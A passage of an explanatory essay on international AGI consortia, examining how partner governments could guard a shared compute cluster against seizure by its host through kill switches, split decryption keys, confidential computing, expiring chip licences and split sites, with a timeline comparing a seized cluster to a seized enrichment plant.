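The models also depend on how dangerous governments believe racing to be. Roussel and colleagues assume a 15% risk of catastrophe from racing, based partly on surveys of researchers. A host whose officials put the risk at 1% would weigh the choice very differently, and the partner most confident that racing is safe is also the most likely to break away.

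### Readier to join, and readier to punish

If countries that can't win alone expect the winner to dominate everyone else, they have a strong reason to join a consortium and to stop any member from leaving with the prize. MacAskill argues that governments that believed AGI was near would do things that now seem far-fetched. They might refuse to supply chips, at great cost to their own companies, or threaten cyberattacks, strikes on data centres or even war. These threats might not need to be very credible, because his plan would require fairly little of the United States.

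The claim that no penalty could match the gain is open to a serious objection, because it counts only the penalties that come after someone has won. Partners who understood the stakes would try to act before then, but they could do so only if they noticed the host breaking away in time. Noticing would be far easier if the host still had to train a new model.

Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt the most drastic threats. They find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival to stop it from doing something that looks harmless. Officials who have never seen superintelligence may also dismiss it as science fiction. The same disbelief would weaken the temptation to seize the cluster, since a government is unlikely to break a treaty to gain something it doesn't believe is possible.

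The danger is therefore greatest when the host believes in the prize before its partners do. This could easily happen if the host's citizens ran the laboratory and saw each new model's results first. The partners could reduce the danger by ensuring that every government received those results at the same time, although if the results were good enough, all of them would learn at once that the prize was within reach.

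## Off-switches, split keys and divided sites as substitutes

If the host realizes before its partners do how much it could gain by seizing the cluster, it can act before their committee meets. Some designers therefore want the machines to require the partners' consent to run, so that a seized cluster stops or stays locked without the partners having to vote. Forethought published one of the most specific plans, by MacAskill, in January 2026.

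### MacAskill's design

The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52% of the equity and half the computing power. MacAskill puts half the data centres there to make the plan acceptable to Washington and to use the country's more plentiful and cheaper electricity. The draft treaty would let one other founder host all the rest.

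Under MacAskill's proposal, the leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the weights and give each founder part of the key, so that unlocking them would require the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). Both measures are meant to stop the United States from taking full control once the project has built AGI.

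Enforcing the agreement takes two-thirds of the votes, so the United States, with 52%, could block any action against itself. It might also be able to pass major decisions alone. Companies can buy up to 23% of the shares, but these carry no votes. If companies bought all of them and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 votes out of 77, or 67.5%, which is just over two-thirds. In MacAskill's summary, two-thirds of the founders must also agree, which would prevent this, but that condition is missing from the draft treaty.

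MacAskill offers all this tentatively. In a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version of the essay, he says he has become more hesitant about such a project. He now thinks it more likely that AI will speed up its own development less dramatically and that ordinary commercial incentives will make AI safe.

### Splitting a key

The project could encrypt the weights and split only the key, which is a long random number. MacAskill suggests Shamir's secret sharing, which lets any *k* of *n* holders rebuild the key, while any smaller group learns nothing about it.

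Suppose the key is 7 and any two of three governments should be able to rebuild it. Whoever sets up the scheme picks a random number, say 3, and draws the line *y* = 7 + 3*x*. Each government receives one of the line's heights at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Only one line passes through two points, so any two governments can work out the line and find its height at *x* = 0, which is 7. A single government has only one point, and a line through it can have any height at *x* = 0. Real systems do this arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number, which keeps every possible key equally likely.

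To require six of the nine shares, the project would replace the line with a curve that has five random coefficients, because six points are needed to determine such a curve. Each founder would hold one share, so the United States would have no more power over the key than New Zealand. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand together would be one share short. Any four founders could keep the weights locked, and the key could still be recovered if three shares were lost, but not four.

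Secret sharing is mature, and a consortium could use it now, but the difficulty starts once six founders agree to release the key. Chips cannot run a large model at a useful speed while its weights are encrypted, so the cluster has to decrypt them and load them into memory, where they may stay for months. Asad and Grunseid (2026) note in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that on an ordinary machine the operator, or anyone with physical access and enough privileges, can read them there. A founder that changes its mind can refuse to supply its share again, but the running cluster no longer needs it.

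### Hiding the weights while they run

Confidential computing is meant to close this gap. The hardware seals off the weights and the users' requests inside the machine, so the operator can run a model but can't read or alter it. Remote attestation lets people elsewhere check this. When the machine starts, the hardware takes a digital fingerprint of the software and signs it with a secret key built in by the manufacturer.

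In a consortium, each founder's own server would check the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of the version the partners had approved. If both checks passed, it would send its key share directly into the sealed area. With six shares, the machine could rebuild the key and decrypt the weights without revealing either to the host. If the host removed the filters or the logging, the fingerprint would change and the servers would withhold their key shares.

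Companies already sell this technology. Asad and Grunseid, who work for a confidential-computing company, measured how much it slows one machine with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. Running models took about 1 to 3% longer with well-configured software and 30 to 40% longer with common settings. Training took 10 to 13% longer. If that held for a whole cluster, a month-long training run would take three or four extra days. But they did not measure traffic between machines, which a cluster of 100,000 chips depends on, or test whether the protection works.

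*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks confidential computing for key parts of AI systems fourth in importance. It adds that fine-tuning needs the same protection as inference. Otherwise, a host could wait until the partners unlocked the weights for routine fine-tuning, then copy them.

The larger problem for a consortium is that engineers designed these systems to resist hostile software rather than physical attack. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports that manufacturers have given up resistance to physical attack to lower running costs. *C8s* (2026), a design for running confidential workloads, explicitly assumes that whoever houses the machines will not attack the hardware. Researchers have shown that people with physical access can defeat current systems cheaply. *Attestable Audit* (2026) therefore recommends that a neutral third party with no reason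 to cheat should house the machines, but after a seizure the host would have both the machines and a strong reason to cheat.

The signatures also depend on the manufacturer's honesty. The main suppliers of this hardware, Nvidia and Intel, are American companies. If the United States were the host, its partners would have to rely on companies that the host can give orders to.

Attestation could also let a minority of partners damage the service. If every change to the software needed six approvals, four founders could block an urgent security fix. They could not stop a running machine, but it might not work again after its next restart.

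### Switches that cut the power

The simplest off-switch disconnects a data centre from the grid and its backup generators. The technology exists, and Scher and Thiergart point out that other countries could probably confirm the shutdown from the site's power use or thermal images. But a remote switch has to be connected to something inside the building, and a prepared host would disconnect it before expelling anyone. The switch is more useful against a rogue operator whose own government wants to keep the agreement.

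MacAskill suspects that the United States would not accept letting its partners hold kill switches. In his fallback, each founder would own a fixed fraction of the chips and could destroy its own at any time. This would impose less on the United States but also restrain it less. If the Americans owned the half of the cluster on their own soil, the partners could deny them only the other half. A government would also hesitate to destroy billions of dollars' worth of its own chips over a suspicion, which would prevent some mistakes but make the threat less believable.

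A switch that any founder could use alone would be dangerous in ordinary times. If each of the nine had an independent 2% chance per year of using it wrongly, through error or in a quarrel over something else, the chance of a wrongful shutdown would be 17% a year. If four founders had to agree to a shutdown, the chance would fall to about one in 50,000, though governments' decisions are not really independent. At the March 2026 rental price, one lost day on 100,000 H100s would cost $5.6 million, and the ministries and hospitals that relied on the model might lose much more.

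One compromise would let any founder pause the cluster for a day, a limited number of times a year, and require four founders to agree to anything longer. A day would be too short to settle a dispute with a host, but it might give four governments enough time to agree by telephone on a longer pause.

### Licences that lapse

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes chips that stop working unless they keep receiving new licences. This is harder for a host to get round than a stop signal, which the host can block. Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits, each controlling some essential operation. A circuit sends out a fresh random number, and the holders of the licensing key sign it. The signed number is a licence that gives the circuit an allowance of operations. When the allowance runs out, the circuit blocks its part of the chip. The allowance is also zero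 whenever the chip is switched on, so a restarted chip needs a new licence.

To use the chip without permission, a host would have to disable most of the off-switch circuits without damaging the parts of the chip they control. Petrie estimates that 10,000 of these circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100. The key could also require signatures from several governments. If six of nine had to approve each renewal, four could stop a seized cluster by doing nothing, without having to prove a breach or hold a vote.

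No chip yet has a built-in off-switch that several parties control jointly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026) reviews 20 hardware mechanisms and lists built-in off-switches among those that still need research and development. It rates control by several parties as speculative because nobody has built a prototype, and cites estimates of 18 months to four years to develop comparable hardware and another four years for it to spread. The website If Anyone Builds It, which publishes a draft treaty against superintelligence, reports no known significant progress and estimates that secure versions will take two to five years. It estimates that adding controls to existing chips might be quicker, taking one or two years if inspectors already knew where the chips were. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuing physical access until such controls are ready.

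A new consortium could require licensing circuits in its next chip order, if a manufacturer would make them, without waiting for the rest of the world to replace its chips. The consortium would replace most of its own within two or three years anyway.

That is doubtful at present. In 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained backdoors, according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor*. Nvidia denied it, and its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that the company's processors "do not and should not have kill switches". Any country that buys chips with a switch held abroad has the same worry, which is why Ansari thinks many states would reject remote disabling for political reasons. Giving every owner a share of control over the switch might ease that worry within a consortium.

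American lawmakers are moving cautiously too. The Chip Security Act would require companies to track where advanced chips are. It was one of three chip-security bills that the Senate was considering for its annual defence bill in November 2026. Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act* supports the bill and quotes a clause that bars reading it as requiring a kill switch. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* objects that the bill would have the Commerce Department study whether to add one later. The Semiconductor Industry Association called tracking "potentially infeasible", but Congressman Bill Foster says that Nvidia privately told him it could be done, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

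Petrie's main concern is a well-funded private group that secretly tries to unlock 10,000 or more stolen chips. He treats a state that openly attacks chips it holds as a harder, more ambitious case. Even a design that met his goal might not protect the partners, because 16 H100s are enough to run a one-terabyte model.

The partners would also struggle to choose how long a licence should last. Petrie suggests days, to allow time to repair a broken connection. But a licence long enough to survive an ordinary outage could also be long enough for a cyberattack. Petrie's allowance is measured in operations, so a host could stretch it by working slowly. The partners would therefore want licences to expire after a set time as well.

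Wrongful halts are a risk here too, because a lost key or a design flaw could disable every chip at once. Petrie proposes backup copies of the keys and several different circuit designs to reduce this risk. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes an option in which an unlicensed chip may slow down instead of stopping, which would keep some services running during a mistake. But in one scheme that Ansari describes, chips fall back to 1% of their normal performance. A 100,000-chip cluster would then still have the computing power of 1,000 chips, and a host could do a lot of damage with that much.

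### What half the chips can do

A host can seize only part of a divided cluster. In MacAskill's design, the United States would get half. A training run of 10²⁶ operations that took a month on the whole cluster would take two months on that half. Losing half the cluster would reduce a host's share of world compute about as much as nine months of the industry's growth at the latest rate. Half the chips would still be plenty for misusing a finished model.

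Inference is easy to divide because different sites can answer different requests. However, each site then needs a complete copy of the weights, so the host gets one.

The partners could avoid this by splitting the model. A model passes each token through a series of layers, and the American site could hold the first half while a European site held the second. Neither site could run the model alone. The two sites would have to exchange data for every token, and a signal takes about 60 milliseconds to cross 6,000 kilometres of optical fibre and return. They could therefore generate at most 16 tokens a second for a single answer, which is several times slower than many current services. The chips could process other requests during the delay.

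Splitting a model's layers between two sites would make the partners depend on one another, much as Intelsat's members did when each controlled its own ground stations. The host could try to train replacements for the layers it lacked, though that would take time and expertise. The split would also let either site stop the whole service, even by accident, and a damaged cable would stop it too.

Training is harder to divide between sites. Developers usually put their chips in one place because communication between distant sites is slow, as Sastry and colleagues note. The chips need to exchange results about once a second. For a model with a trillion weights, one full set of updates at two bytes per weight would take 27 minutes to cross a 10 Gbit/s connection and 16 seconds to cross one a hundred times faster, so with either connection the sites would spend nearly all their time waiting for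 data.

Newer methods let each site train alone for longer before combining results. Ansari reports that start-ups have used them to train models with up to ten billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are a hundredth the size of the one in the example, and it is unclear how much quality or time a frontier developer would lose with these methods. The rounds of training that reward good answers should be easier to spread across sites, since the chips spend much of that time generating answers.

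A consortium could instead train each model at one site and then send it to the others. That would avoid most of the delay, but the training site would need nearly all of the newest chips, and its host would get each new model first.

### A seizure from the first hour to the first year

Suppose the United States, after careful preparation, seizes the half of the cluster on its soil just after the partners have renewed the licences. Suppose too that every device exists and works, that licences expire after one day, and that it takes six founders to renew them or unlock the weights. The table compares what would take effect at each point with what would happen if the Netherlands seized the Almelo enrichment plant to make a bomb.

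| Time since seizure | What acts on the cluster | Protection it restores | The seized enrichment plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | Attestation blocks changes to the software | Joint consent, in part | The centrifuges keep spinning |
| One day | The chip licences lapse | Joint consent and response time | Staff are still changing how the cascades work |
| One month | The stored weights stay locked, and the partners run their own copy | Withheld know-how, in part | The host may have enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb |
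| One year | Partners withhold new chips | Mutual dependence and cost of breach | The plant still works but cannot easily expand |

In the first hour, the Americans expel the foreign staff and disconnect the power switch. The model is already in memory, so it keeps answering requests. The American host cannot load a version without filters, because the partners would not release its key. But the host's agencies can still use the model for anything the approved software allows, and nobody abroad can see their requests. Once the host has cut the site's connections, none of these devices restores the partners' presence there.

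By the end of the first day, the licences have expired and the chips stop. The partners now have time to negotiate, since the host gains little from an idle cluster. The host could still have finished a cyberattack before the chips stopped if the approved software allowed security work. A cluster built from the chips that exist in 2026 would keep running.

After a month, the outcome depends largely on whether American engineers have copied the weights out of the sealed memory. If they have, the licences hardly matter, because American companies own plenty of other chips. If they have not, they cannot use the file in storage without shares from five more founders. The other eight can still combine six shares and run the model on their half of the cluster. The United States would have lost the shared model, while its partners would have lost half their computing power. A host with few chips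 of its own would be much worse off, because the licences would deny it the computing power as well.

Even with the file locked, however, the host would still know how to train a model. Within a year, the United States could probably train a replacement on its companies' chips. By then the partners' best leverage would be the supply of new chips and chipmaking machines, which they could withhold without any special device.

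The enrichment plant has no comparable lock, so its centrifuges can keep running without outside authorization. They do need uranium, but one bomb takes about six tonnes of natural uranium, and Almelo uses about 24 tonnes a day at full capacity, so the host would probably find enough on site. It would run short only if it tried to keep the commercial business going.

It would also take years for a shortage of parts to hold the host back. The host would run short of specialists sooner, because the plant's ordinary operators do not build weapons. The host of an AI cluster needs far fewer people once it gets past the locks.
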